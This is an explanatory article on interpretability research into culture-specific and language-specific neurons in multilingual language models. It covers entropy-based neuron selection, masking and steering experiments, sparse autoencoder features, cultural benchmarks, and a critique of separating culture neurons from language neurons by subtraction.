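# Culture-specific neurons and language-specific neurons in large language models

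## Neurons, layers and the problem of separating culture from language

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Some of what it learns in training concerns particular places, such as what people there eat, how they greet guests and what they tell pollsters about religion. Several research groups have searched these models for the units that carry this information, which they call culture-specific neurons. They have also tried to distinguish these from language-specific neurons, which are active mainly on text in one language.

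When a user asks in Persian what Iranians usually eat for breakfast, the model has to read Persian, retrieve information about Iran and answer in Persian. In principle, researchers can tell which neurons respond to the language and which to the culture by changing one at a time. If the same question is asked in English, the Persian neurons should become inactive while the Iran neurons stay active. The reverse should happen if the user asks in Persian about breakfast in Mexico. The separation is less clean in real models, and published results disagree about which layers contain the culture neurons. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, found them mostly in the upper layers, near the output, while Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, found them in the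 shallow to middle layers, nearer the input.

### Layers and neurons

The model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. Every vector then passes through a stack of layers. A layer doesn't replace the vector; it adds to it:

r(l) = r(l−1) + a(l) + h(l)

Here r(l) is a token's vector after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention module, and h(l) that of its feed-forward part, the MLP. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, so the vector for "breakfast" can reflect an earlier "Iranians". The MLP works on one token at a time, and much factual recall seems to happen there. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

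Recent models use a gated MLP:

h = (act(xW₁) ⊗ xW₃) W₂

The input x is the token's vector as it enters the MLP. Multiplying it by W₁ gives a much longer list of numbers, and the function act lets positive numbers through while holding strongly negative ones at or near zero. Multiplying x by a second matrix, W₃, gives another list of the same length. ⊗ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and W₂ brings the result back to the original size. In this literature, a neuron is one column of W₁ together with act, so its activation is a single number for each token. This number works as a gate, because when it is zero, the matching entry of the product is zero whatever the value from W₃, and the matching row of W₂ adds nothing to the residual stream. One can think of the column of W₁ as a pattern to detect and the row of W₂ as what the neuron adds to the residual stream when that pattern is present.

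Yamamoto and colleagues count 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and 737,280 in Google's gemma-3-12b-it. They also search units in the attention modules, whereas Namazifard and Galke search only the MLP, so the two papers' neuron counts are not strictly comparable.

### Masking, and how to tell whether it worked

Masking, or ablating, a neuron means holding its activation at zero while the model runs to see what the model can no longer do. If a team masks 8,000 neurons that it has linked to culture and the model gets worse at cultural questions, those neurons may have carried cultural information, or the model might have gotten worse after losing any 8,000 neurons. Both teams therefore also mask the same number of randomly chosen neurons, which is called a size-matched random control.

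Yamamoto and colleagues masked ten random draws of neurons per model. In gemma-3-12b-it, masking 8,087 random neurons lowered accuracy on one set of cultural questions only slightly, from 64.2 to 63.6 per cent. The larger gemma-3-27b-it was more sensitive. With 14,273 random neurons masked, its accuracy on another set averaged 78.3 per cent, with a standard deviation of 7 points across draws. Comparison with a single random draw could therefore make a set of neurons look special or ordinary by chance. The team also tested the masked models on tasks that need no cultural knowledge, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. If those scores fall just as far, the neurons have a more general function.

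Accuracy on questions is one yardstick. The other is perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log P(token i | the tokens before it) )

Lower perplexity is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among ten equally likely tokens. Namazifard and Galke judge their masking by perplexity, while Yamamoto and colleagues judge theirs by accuracy. The choice matters because a model that can no longer handle Persian verb endings will have higher perplexity on a Persian text about Iran, even if it has lost no knowledge about Iran.

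### From one language to a shared space and back

The dispute over depth matters because most researchers in this field assume that the layers of a multilingual model do three jobs in turn. The early layers, roughly the first third, map the input language into a space that languages share. The middle third works out the meaning there, and the upper third turns the result back into a particular language. On this account, a culture neuron in the middle layers is a good candidate for storing knowledge about Iran, while one near the output may only help spell Persian words. Yamamoto and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis to explain the upper-layer neurons that Namazifard and Galke found.

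The idea grew out of work on mBERT, an earlier multilingual model that reads text but does not generate it. Researchers found that its early layers were language-specific and were followed by layers shared across languages. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) then examined models that also generate text. It studied Llama-2, a family of open models with 32 to 80 layers, trained on text that was about 90 per cent English. One prompt gave four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, "fleur", for the model to translate. After every layer, the researchers took the last token's vector and applied the matrix that is normally used only after the final layer, a method called the logit lens. The first half of the layers produced no sensible word. Around the middle, the probability of the English word "flower" rose sharply, and in the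 last five layers the Chinese word replaced it as the most likely output.

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) proposed that the model works in an abstract "concept space" that lies closer to English than to other languages, not that it translates into English and starts again from there. *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024), the other origin of the three-stage account, makes the more literal claim that the model reasons in English and then generates in the user's language. It also proposes that, in the middle stage, attention does the English reasoning while the MLPs supply knowledge in many languages. If that is right, the middle MLPs are the place to look for knowledge about Iran.

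Later work has mostly kept the three stages but disagreed about how close the middle one is to English. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found that words that carry a lot of meaning first appear in a form close to English, even when the input and output are both in French, German, Dutch or Mandarin. *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis* (2025) reports a mix of well-resourced languages, with English dominant, until about the last four layers. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) links the middle stage's bias to whichever language dominates the training data, which need not be English.

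Much of this evidence comes from reading a model's internal states and leaves open whether the model uses what the researcher reads there. *When Meanings Meet* (2026) criticises many of the neuron studies on similar grounds. Activation patching, in which researchers copy an internal state from one run into another and see what changes, is a stronger test. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, took sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in the other, and copied the last token's vector from the good run into the bad one, one layer at a time. In gemma-3-4b, which has 34 layers, a vector copied at layers 15 to 16 could switch the output to English, and a vector from an unrelated sentence did so just as well. Whether the vector came from the same sentence began to matter only at layer 17. On a reading test, copying the matching vector gave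 22 per cent accuracy at layer 16 and 71 per cent at layer 17. The output settled on a particular non-English language only at layer 24. Two other models showed the same order at different depths.

So the shared middle stage has causal support, but the order of events is less clear than the three-stage account suggests. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites patching experiments in which the model determines the language before the concept, which fits poorly with the late layer 24. The stage boundaries also differ between models. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) divides a 24-layer model into layers 0–9, 10–15 and 16–23 based on its observed behaviour, leaving only six layers for the middle stage.

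Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, go further and doubt that any layer is free of language-specific information. They ran the same parliamentary sentences in Portuguese, Spanish and French through Llama 3.2 1B, a small model with 16 layers, and averaged the vectors within each sentence. In layers 1, 8 and 16 alike, 98 to 99 per cent of sentences lay closest to the average for their own language. This shows that a sentence's language can be identified from its vectors, but not that later layers use the information. The result still counts against the strongest version of the three-stage account, in which language information disappears in the middle layers, at least for a model of this size. A neuron in a middle layer may therefore be responding to a language, such as Persian, rather than to a culture.

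### What researchers test as culture

In these experiments, "culture" means whatever a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions) can score. Four benchmarks recur, covering three rather different things: everyday facts, etiquette and survey values.

The main source for everyday facts is *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from 500 question templates about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work. People from 16 countries and regions answered the same questions, in 13 languages. A typical multiple-choice item is "What is a common snack for preschool kids in the UK?", with cookie, egg, fruit and jelly as the options. The wrong options are other countries' answers, so knowing what a snack is isn't enough to pick the right one.

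For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked people to turn facts from their own lives into questions that a model would get wrong. One question is what Singaporeans usually use to reserve seats (a packet of tissues). Five people from the region checked each of the 1,696 questions, which cover 45 countries and regions. Chiu and colleagues point out that a program can get 40 per cent of the easy version right without seeing the questions, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. It picks the option whose numerical representation is closest to that of the country's name. Yamamoto and colleagues used the easy version, so some of the ability they measure could be word association.

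*NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,633 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries. In one, Michael eats everything on his plate at a friend's dinner to show how much he enjoyed it. According to the benchmark, this is unacceptable in Egypt because a guest should leave a little food as a sign of abundance. The stories contain no hint of place, so the model being tested has to combine each story with a country named separately. A language model wrote the stories from the *Cultural Atlas*, an Australian educational resource, so the norms are the ones that resource describes.

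*WorldValuesBench* (Zhao, Mondal and colleagues, 2024) tests models on values by turning the World Values Survey, with some 94,000 respondents in 64 countries and territories, into a prediction task. The model is given details about a person, such as where they live and how much schooling they had, and has to predict how they rated the importance of leisure time, from 1 (very important) to 4 (not at all important). Unlike the question about tissues in Singapore, this one has no correct answer, only a distribution of replies.

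All four benchmarks use countries as stand-ins for cultures, though BLEnD includes a few regions within countries, such as West Java and Assam, and WorldValuesBench adds other facts about the respondent. Country labels hide a good deal of disagreement. In BLEnD, the most popular answer to a question got, on average, 3.16 votes out of 5. An "Iran neuron" is therefore at best a neuron for the answers given by a handful of Iranian annotators or a majority of Iranian respondents.

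### The confound

Text about a culture is mostly in that culture's language. If researchers look for neurons that are active on Persian proverbs, etiquette advice and survey statements but inactive on the German equivalents, many of the neurons they find will simply be neurons for the Persian language. Namazifard and Galke deal with this by removing the neurons that are also specific to the language. But each of their six cultures has a different language (English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian), so the data include no case in which the culture changes while the language stays the same.

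Spain and Mexico offer a way to separate culture from language because they share Spanish but differ in customs. *Tortilla* is a potato omelette in Madrid and a flatbread in Mexico City, and a neuron that responds only to Spanish can't help a model choose between them. Myung and colleagues found a gap of 4.35 percentage points between GPT-4's scores on Spain and on Mexico, with both sets of questions in Spanish. Between South and North Korea, with both sets in Korean, the gap was 31.63 points, and the model often answered about North Korea as if it were the South. Spain and Mexico are the less demanding test, since their annotators gave some of the most similar answers of any pair in BLEnD. Yamamoto and colleagues report that masking Mexico's neurons hurts answers about Spain, which could be due to the common language or a real overlap in customs. Their questions were in English, which makes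 it harder to attribute the effect directly to the Spanish language, though the model may well have learned about both countries from Spanish text.

The opposite comparison holds the country fixed and changes the language, for instance by asking about Iran first in Persian and then in English. This can also mislead, because if the English answer is worse, the model may just lack the English words for a dish it knows in Persian. In a test that uses only English, every question has to name the country, so a neuron that responds to the word "Iran" can be mistaken for one that holds knowledge about Iran.

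### Continued pretraining

Few countries train a large model from scratch. Developers usually build a national model through continued pretraining, in which they take a finished open model, the base, and train it further on new raw text, often in one national language, with the same task of predicting the next token. Producing a derivative this way costs far less than training a new model, but it can damage the base's existing abilities, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Ahuja and Blevins (2026), in *Specializing Without Forgetting*, trained gemma-3-4b further on 25 billion tokens in 32 languages. On the Slavic languages in the mix, the model became better at predicting text, with average perplexity improving from 7.66 to 6.41, but its accuracy on a reading comprehension test fell from 72 to 62 per cent.

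For developers building an Iranian model on a foreign base, the training data confounds language with culture, because a large Persian corpus teaches both Persian and information about Iran. A fall in perplexity does not show how much of each the model has learned. If the training mostly changes the layers that read and write Persian, the derived model may write excellent Persian but still rely on what the base model learned about Iran, which may have come largely from English text. If the training changes the neurons that hold cultural content, it can correct errors in that knowledge but also overwrite parts that were right.

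## How language-specific neurons are found and what they control

To distinguish neurons specific to Iranian culture from neurons specific to Persian, researchers first need to identify the Persian ones. *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) proposed the score that most teams now use for this, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). Computing it requires only text in several languages and a count of how often each neuron fires on each language, without test questions or extra training.

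### Computing LAPE

Tang and colleagues ran Wikipedia text through the model, 100 million tokens per language. For each neuron they recorded p(k), the fraction of tokens in language k on which its activation was above zero. They then divided each fraction by the sum over all languages, so that the results add up to one, and took the entropy:

q(k) = p(k) / Σ p(j)

LAPE = − Σ q(k) ln q(k)

The entropy is low when one language accounts for most of a neuron's activity. For example, a neuron might fire on 40 per cent of Danish tokens and on 2 per cent of the tokens in each of five other languages. These fractions sum to 0.50, so Danish has a share of 0.8 and each of the others has 0.04. The entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 5 × 0.04 ln 0.04, or about 0.82 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A neuron that fires equally often on all six languages has the maximum entropy, ln 6, or about 1.79 nats.

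| Invented neuron | Danish | Swedish | Each of four others | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish only | 40% | 2% | 2% | 0.82 |
| Danish and Swedish | 40% | 40% | 2% | 1.06 |
| Danish, but rarely active | 4% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.82 |
| All six alike | 40% | 40% | 40% | 1.79 |

The rarely active neuron scores as well as the busy Danish one because dividing by the sum discards how often a neuron fires overall. Tang and colleagues therefore required a neuron's activation probability to reach a threshold on at least one language, and set that threshold at the 95th percentile of all activation probabilities in the model. In LLaMA-2 70B, the largest model they studied closely, the threshold was 0.515, so even the busy Danish neuron in the table would have failed. From the neurons that passed, they kept the lowest-scoring ones, up to 1 per cent of the model's neurons, and assigned each to every language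 on which it reached the threshold, so a neuron can belong to more than one language.

### What masking did

In LLaMA-2 70B, this method selected about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons. Six of the seven languages had roughly 5,000 to 6,200 each, and English had 836. Tang and colleagues suspect that a model trained mainly on English needs few English-specific neurons. The count would also be low if the neurons that handle English fire on every language, because LAPE would then score them as general.

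Masking the neurons of one language raised perplexity mostly on that language. It also made the model's answers in that language worse. GPT-4 rated the Chinese answers on a scale of 1 to 10, and the average was 4.30 with no masking, 4.18 with random neurons masked, and 2.46 with the Chinese neurons masked. Masking also affected related languages. With the Spanish neurons masked, the average rating of French answers fell from 4.19 to 2.57, almost as far as with the French neurons masked (2.50). About a quarter of the Chinese and Japanese neurons were the same, which Tang and colleagues attributed to shared characters.

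In one example, the masked model was asked in Simplified Chinese to describe standing on top of Everest. Its answer was still relevant, describing excitement at reaching the summit, but it was in Traditional characters, with English sentences in between and Latin letters inside the mountain's name.

Most of the neurons were in the earliest and latest layers. The second layer alone had about 7,000 and each of the last four had more than 1,000, while layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each. This fits the three-stage account, in which the middle layers work in a space shared across languages.

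### Newer models, more languages

The early peak did not appear in four newer models. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Nemo-12B and the 8B and 32B versions of Aya-Expanse. In Llama-3.1, the language neurons were concentrated in layers 17 to 28, with a peak at 27 and 28, and few were in layers 0 to 15. The other three models looked similar. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the discrepancy comes from differences in architecture or training data, and point out that Tang and colleagues had already seen a late concentration in BLOOM, a model with a more even mix of languages. This complicates the search for culture neurons, because Namazifard and Galke found most of theirs in the upper layers too.

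Gurgurov and colleagues also report that languages in non-Latin scripts have more specialised neurons. In Llama-3.1, Tibetan had 1,492, Hindi 781 and Chinese 681, compared with 284 for German and 61 for English. But Arabic (400) and Russian (394) had fewer than Danish (431), and Maltese, also written in the Latin alphabet, had 617. A language's scarcity in the training data may matter as much as its script.

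Related languages shared many of their neurons. Swedish and Danish had 290 in common, more than two-thirds of each language's set, while Chinese, Tibetan and Hindi shared few with languages in Latin script. This pattern may not hold for every model or method. *Linguistic Neuron Overlap Patterns to Facilitate Cross-lingual Transfer on Low-resource Languages* (2025) cites earlier work on BLOOM in which similar languages did not share many neurons.

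The team then tried to change the language the model answers in. They asked six simple questions, such as "Where are you from?", in each of the 21 languages, without saying which language to reply in. While the model ran, they switched off the neurons of the question's language and raised those of a target language by adding each neuron's average activation on that language. With the lowest-scoring 5 per cent of neurons, Llama-3.1 replied in the target language 55 per cent of the time. When they didn't switch off the question language's neurons, the figure was 43 per cent. It was also 43 per cent when they switched those neurons off but replaced the target neurons' activations with the average, as Tang and colleagues had done, instead of adding to them. This may be because replacing an activation erases the information the neuron carried about the sentence. The model was easiest to switch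 into well-resourced languages such as German, Japanese and Korean.

Switching neurons off without choosing a replacement language revealed a rough order of fallback languages. With the English neurons off, Llama-3.1 answered a few English questions in Spanish, French or Russian. With the French neurons off as well, most of the answers that switched language were in Russian. Some answers stayed in English in both cases.

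### Script, language or choice of output

A neuron that fires mainly on Hindi text could be doing at least three things. It could respond to the Devanagari script and its tokens, represent Hindi as a language, with its grammar and vocabulary, regardless of script, or push the model to write Hindi next. LAPE can't distinguish these because they occur together in ordinary Hindi text.

*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) used an automatic transliterator to rewrite text from a range of languages in Latin letters, which changes the script but keeps the words. It then identified language neurons separately for the original and romanised text. The Jaccard similarity between the two sets, which is the number of neurons in both divided by the number in either, was typically below 0.3. Overlap with English was close to zero,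 so the model was not simply treating romanised Hindi as English. Even dropping the accents from the romanised text changed the set considerably. Larger models translated romanised text reasonably well, so a failure to understand it doesn't explain the low overlap.

Verma and colleagues call the sets nearly disjoint, which is a little strong, because two sets of equal size with a Jaccard similarity of 0.3 share 46 per cent of their neurons. Automatic transliteration may also differ from the informal Hindi in Latin letters that the model was trained on. Still, a neuron for Hindi as a language should be identified in both alphabets, and most were not.

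Conversely, shuffling the words in each sentence keeps the script and the tokens but destroys the grammar. The sets of language-specific neurons stayed much the same after shuffling, with overlaps often above 0.7 for languages with distinctive scripts such as Thai and Korean. These neurons therefore respond mostly to something other than word order.

A minority of neurons appeared in both the native and the romanised set, and these are the best candidates for representing the language itself. A simple linear model could predict a language's family, syntax and sound system better from their activity than from that of the script-bound neurons. But they had little effect on the output. In Llama-3.2-1B, Verma and colleagues replaced their activations on Hindi text with averages from English, and perplexity rose by only 5 per cent. When they did the same to the neurons tied to native-script Hindi,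 the model switched to fluent English. According to the paper's abstract, generation depends most on neurons that are insensitive to surface form. This matches the word-order results, where zeroing the neurons that persist when words are shuffled multiplied Hindi perplexity by 2.79, but it conflicts with the romanisation results, where the script-bound neurons had more effect on the output.

Steering experiments test the choice of output language, because the question is in one language and the intervention favours another. The 55 per cent success rate above is evidence that LAPE neurons collectively influence that choice. Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, report over 90 per cent on average across 15 languages, but by a more lenient measure. They count amplification as successful if it makes the target-language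 answer more likely relative to the original-language answer, even if the model would still give the original-language answer. Indonesian and Malay, which are very similar, stayed near 50 per cent in most models.

None of this shows that any single neuron does only one of the three jobs. A set of several hundred neurons can easily contain some that detect the script, a few for the language itself, and some that promote its words near the output.

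### Features instead of neurons

Another drawback of single neurons is that many respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to convert one of the model's internal states into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and then reconstruct the state from that list. Researchers call each entry in the list a feature and hope it stands for one thing.

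Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for language-specific features in the residual streams of Gemma 2 and Llama-3.1. They scored each feature by its average activation on one language minus its average on the others, a simpler measure than LAPE. In most languages, a single feature per layer scored well above the rest, whereas neuron studies identify hundreds of neurons. The team removed a feature by subtracting the part of the residual stream vector that lies along the feature's direction. Removing the top two features for a language hurt predictions in that language far more than in others. In some layers, removing the top two French features together hurt French predictions more than removing each alone would suggest, though in several layers one of the two was also a top feature for Spanish.

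Deng and colleagues' most useful experiment for the three-way question mixes languages within a sentence. They replaced the noun at the end of a sentence with one from another language. After a Spanish beginning, a French or Korean noun activated the Spanish feature more strongly than the same noun did alone, and activated its own language's feature less. The noun's script was the same in both cases, so these features track more than script and tokens. The Spanish feature might represent either the language of the sentence or the language to write next, because a model that has read half a sentence of Spanish is likely to continue in Spanish.

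*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) combined the two approaches by computing LAPE over features. To count as language-specific, a feature had to be active on more than 10 per cent of tokens and in at least 98 per cent of examples in one language, and its activation rate in every other language had to be less than half as high. In Llama 3.2 1B, 540 of about two million features met these criteria, mostly in the middle to late layers. Features shared by nine or more of the 15 languages were in earlier layers. Suppressing the language-specific features raised perplexity in the target language and affected other languages less than suppressing LAPE neurons did.

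Another language model writes a description of each feature after reading the passages that activate it most. Some of these descriptions are about culture as much as language. Two Korean features, in layers 10 and 12, were described as responding to King Sejong and the invention of the Korean alphabet, a Thai one in layer 5 to the word "Thailand", and a Portuguese one in layer 7 to "Brazil". So a search for language-specific units can bring in units that respond to a country, and anyone who subtracts them as "language" may also remove some information about culture. The descriptions need some caution, because a feature that is active on a tenth of all Korean tokens can't be only about King Sejong. Andrylie and colleagues warn that the strongest examples can mislead, and one "Japanese" feature responded most strongly to fragments of Bulgarian words.

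The text used to train the autoencoder also matters. The autoencoders that Deng and colleagues and Andrylie and colleagues used for Gemma were trained mainly on English. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) compares autoencoders trained on English Wikipedia with otherwise identical ones trained on many languages. It finds that the multilingual ones control the output language with less damage to the text, though the advantage is clear in Gemma-2-9B and only slight in Llama-3.1-8B. It also reports that steering works best at layers where shared and language-specific signals are balanced, which are not necessarily the layers with the most language-specific units.

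### Do the neurons help with tasks?

If a language's neurons stored what the model knows in that language, strengthening them should improve its answers in that language and masking them should make those answers worse. In *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo on a task in English and tested them in languages such as Hindi, Urdu and Vietnamese. On XNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, setting the target language's neurons to their average activation changed Llama 3.1's accuracy by one percentage point or less. Fine-tuning only those neurons did no better than fine-tuning random ones.

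Mondal and colleagues also conclude that zeroing the neurons raises perplexity but does little harm to task performance. This holds for XNLI, where Llama's Hindi accuracy fell from 75.0 to 74.4 per cent. But it seems inconsistent with their figures for XQuAD, a question-answering test, where zeroing the LAPE neurons cut exact matches from 38 to 23 per cent in Hindi and from 56 to 33 per cent in Chinese. The results probably differ because XNLI requires only a label, while in XQuAD the model must write the answer in Hindi or Chinese.

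Multiple-choice tests support this reading. *CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) masked LAPE neurons in LLaMA-2-7B. Masking the Vietnamese neurons changed accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test from 37.2 to 38.3 per cent, and masking the Chinese ones changed accuracy on a Chinese exam from 34.7 to 34.1 per cent. Masking the same number of random neurons lowered accuracy more, to 36.0 and 31.7 per cent. With four options, guessing scores 25 per cent, so accuracy had little room to fall. But *CRANE* also found no drop in open-ended Chinese or Vietnamese answers, which conflicts with the large losses that Tang and colleagues saw in the 70B model.

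One proposed method selects neurons by how much each contributes to the model's predictions, traced backwards from the output. Masking the Vietnamese neurons it selected lowered the Vietnamese score to 22.3 per cent. It also lowered the English score from 45.8 to 35.2, so these neurons affect Vietnamese but are not strongly specific to it.

Amplification has had somewhat better results. Across six models, Rahmanisa and colleagues found that amplifying a language's own neurons changed accuracy on a test of factual knowledge by 0.2 to 1.0 points on average, with larger gains for a few languages. Amplifying another language's neurons lowered accuracy on a commonsense test by 3 to 7 points. Gurgurov and colleagues report improvements of up to 10 or 20 per cent, most consistently in translation and question answering, which they attribute to their gentler method of adding to activations. Models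 score higher on both tasks when they stay in the right language, so part of the gain may come from that rather than better understanding.

### What the score misses

LAPE counts only whether an activation is above zero, so 0.01 counts the same as 5 and negative values don't count. But the activation functions in recent models can output small negative values, and Mondal and colleagues argue that these can carry information too. When they set the threshold at a high percentile of the activations instead of at zero, they got a largely different set of neurons.

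LAPE's low-entropy criterion also excludes neurons that help process several languages. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) describes neurons that help move a token's vector between the spaces of different languages. It identifies two types, the first mostly language-specific and the second mostly not, so LAPE would miss many neurons of the second type.

LAPE selects a fixed share of neurons, by convention 1 per cent, however specialised they are. When Gurgurov and colleagues raised the cutoff to 5 per cent, the number of Danish neurons in Llama-3.1 grew from 431 to 3,344, while the number of English neurons grew only from 61 to 151. The fixed total also means that selecting more neurons for one language leaves fewer places for others. At 1 per cent, the total for that model is about 4,600 neurons, and Tibetan accounts for 1,492 of them, nearly a third.

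Finally, a neuron is specific only relative to the languages compared, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. In the table above, a neuron for Danish and Swedish scores 1.06, but if Swedish were replaced by a language on which the neuron rarely fires, it would score 0.82 and look specific to Danish. Script makes this worse. Persian is the only one of the six languages Namazifard and Galke compare that uses Arabic script, so a neuron that responds to Arabic letters in general would look specific to Persian.

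## Subtracting language neurons from culture neurons

Because text about Denmark is mostly in Danish, Namazifard and Galke tried to separate the neurons for Danish culture from those for the Danish language by subtraction. They applied the entropy score to Wikipedia to find language-specific neurons, and to text they chose for its cultural content to find culture-specific ones. They then removed each language's neurons from the associated culture's set and called the remainder pure culture neurons. In the version they published in December 2025, they conclude that one can adjust culture neurons "largely independently" of language neurons.

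The subtraction works only if the Wikipedia search finds all the neurons that handle the language. Any it misses will stay in the culture set, mislabeled as culture neurons. The number it misses depends on the two bodies of text and the cut-offs.

### The cultural text

The paper's dataset, MUREL, combines 69 existing datasets and has 85.2 million tokens, from 10.8 million for Persian to 19.9 million for German. The paper cites collections of Danish and Russian idioms, Persian irony and Chinese questions about morality, which are presumably among the 69. Idioms show how hard it is to separate language from culture. The Danish equivalent of "kill two birds with one stone" is *slå to fluer med ét smæk* ("hit two flies with one swat"), and a model that can't complete the phrase has lost a piece of Danish vocabulary as much as a piece of Danish culture.

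Namazifard and Galke also turned survey questions with fixed answers into full sentences, such as *Familie ist wichtig in meinem Leben* ("Family is important in my life"). Most people in Denmark, Iran or China would probably agree, so little about the sentence is German except the language. A neuron that fires on it is more likely to be responding to German words than to a German attitude to family.

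Nothing in the appendix indicates that MUREL contains text about one culture written in another culture's language. The appendix identifies the six cultures by language codes (EN, DE, DA, ZH, RU and FA) and gives one token count for each, so readers can't tell how much of the Persian portion, if any, is in English. The paper also cites several corpora of Swiss German dialect. If these are in the German portion, "German culture" means roughly anything in German, including text from Switzerland.

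### From culture neurons to pure culture neurons

Culture activation probability entropy (CAPE) is LAPE with cultures in place of languages. Namazifard and Galke computed CAPE on 10 million tokens of MUREL per culture and LAPE on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia per language. For each score, they selected the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest values.

A neuron that CAPE selects for Danish culture and LAPE selects for the Danish language is a compound neuron. If LAPE does not select it for Danish, it is a pure culture neuron. A pure culture neuron may still have something to do with language, because the definition only requires it to fall outside LAPE's lowest 1 per cent.

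The two authors applied this to Llama-2-7b, Llama-3.1-8b, Qwen2.5-7b and Gemma-3-12b. On average, 56.7 per cent of the culture neurons were pure. In Llama-3.1-8b, both language and culture neurons were concentrated in the upper layers. Llama-2-7b, which Meta trained mostly on English, had a smaller second peak in the lowest layers. The pure neurons followed the same pattern as the others but were sparser.

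Namazifard and Galke interpret this as a hierarchy, in which early layers capture low-level linguistic patterns and the top layers encode higher-level meaning. That is hard to reconcile with the three-stage account, in which the middle layers handle meaning and the upper layers turn it back into a particular language. The pure neurons and the language neurons might also lie at similar depths because the pure set consists largely of language neurons that LAPE narrowly failed to identify. One would expect to find those in the same layers as the language neurons it did identify.

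### What masking showed

To test what the neurons do, Namazifard and Galke masked them by setting them to zero, then measured perplexity on 100,000 tokens per culture that they had not used to find the neurons. They separately masked the language neurons, all the culture neurons, the pure culture neurons and the compound ones. In Llama-3.1-8b, masking a culture's full set raised perplexity on that culture's text the most. Masking only the pure neurons had the second-largest effect, about 76.3 per cent of the full set's. Perplexity on text from the other five cultures hardly changed. Namazifard and Galke report similar patterns in all four models.

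The best evidence for their interpretation is that the pure neurons did more damage than the language neurons. If the pure neurons were only weaker language neurons, one might expect them to do less. But the comparison favours the culture neurons, because CAPE selected them for being active on MUREL and the test text also came from MUREL. LAPE selected its neurons on Wikipedia, which has few jokes, idioms or first-person statements. A neuron that responds to conversational Danish but contains no information about Denmark could easily matter more for predicting MUREL than one that responds to the Danish of encyclopedia articles.

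The authors also point out that pure neurons account for 76.3 per cent of the effect but make up, on average, 56.7 per cent of the culture neurons. These two figures are not directly comparable, because the effects of masking two sets of neurons separately need not sum to the effect of masking both. If some pure and compound neurons work only in combination, masking either set disrupts the same function. Masking the compound neurons alone might then produce half of the full effect, and the two shares would sum to more than 100 per cent.

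The control was to mask random neurons, as many as were identified per culture on average, which would be about 765 in Llama-3.1-8b. Perplexity barely changed. This rules out the possibility that losing any 765 neurons would do the same damage, but it doesn't show whether the identified neurons are specific to culture or to language, since masking Danish-language neurons would also damage Danish text more than masking random ones. The small effect on other cultures' text doesn't show this either, because masking Danish-language neurons should also have little effect on Persian text.

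A more informative control would mask Danish neurons that LAPE ranks just outside its cut-off, matched to the pure neurons by number, layer and how often they fire on Danish. Another option is to compare the effect of masking the pure neurons on different Danish texts. If perplexity rose as much on a chemistry textbook as on etiquette advice, they would probably be language neurons. If it rose much more on the etiquette advice, the case that they are culture neurons would be stronger. Namazifard and Galke acknowledge that perplexity is a narrow test and call for tests of the model's behaviour on other tasks.

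### How a language neuron becomes a pure culture neuron

Suppose a neuron responds to the Danish language but has no role in storing facts about Denmark. It fires on 40 per cent of Danish tokens in both Wikipedia and MUREL. It also fires on 2.5 per cent of the tokens in each of the other five languages on Wikipedia, perhaps because articles in those languages contain Danish names, and on 2 per cent in MUREL, which has fewer such names. Suppose also that the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy in each run are those with an entropy below 0.90.

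| Text | Danish tokens | Each of five others | Entropy | Below 0.90? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (LAPE) | 40% | 2.5% | 0.93 | No |
| MUREL (CAPE) | 40% | 2% | 0.82 | Yes |

CAPE selects the neuron and LAPE doesn't, so it counts as a pure neuron for Danish culture. A difference of half a percentage point in how often it fires on other languages has changed its label. The label could also change with no difference in the neuron's activity, because the 1 per cent cut-off depends on how all the other neurons score. If the cut-off were 0.80 on Wikipedia and 0.90 on MUREL, a neuron that scored 0.85 on both would also count as a pure culture neuron.

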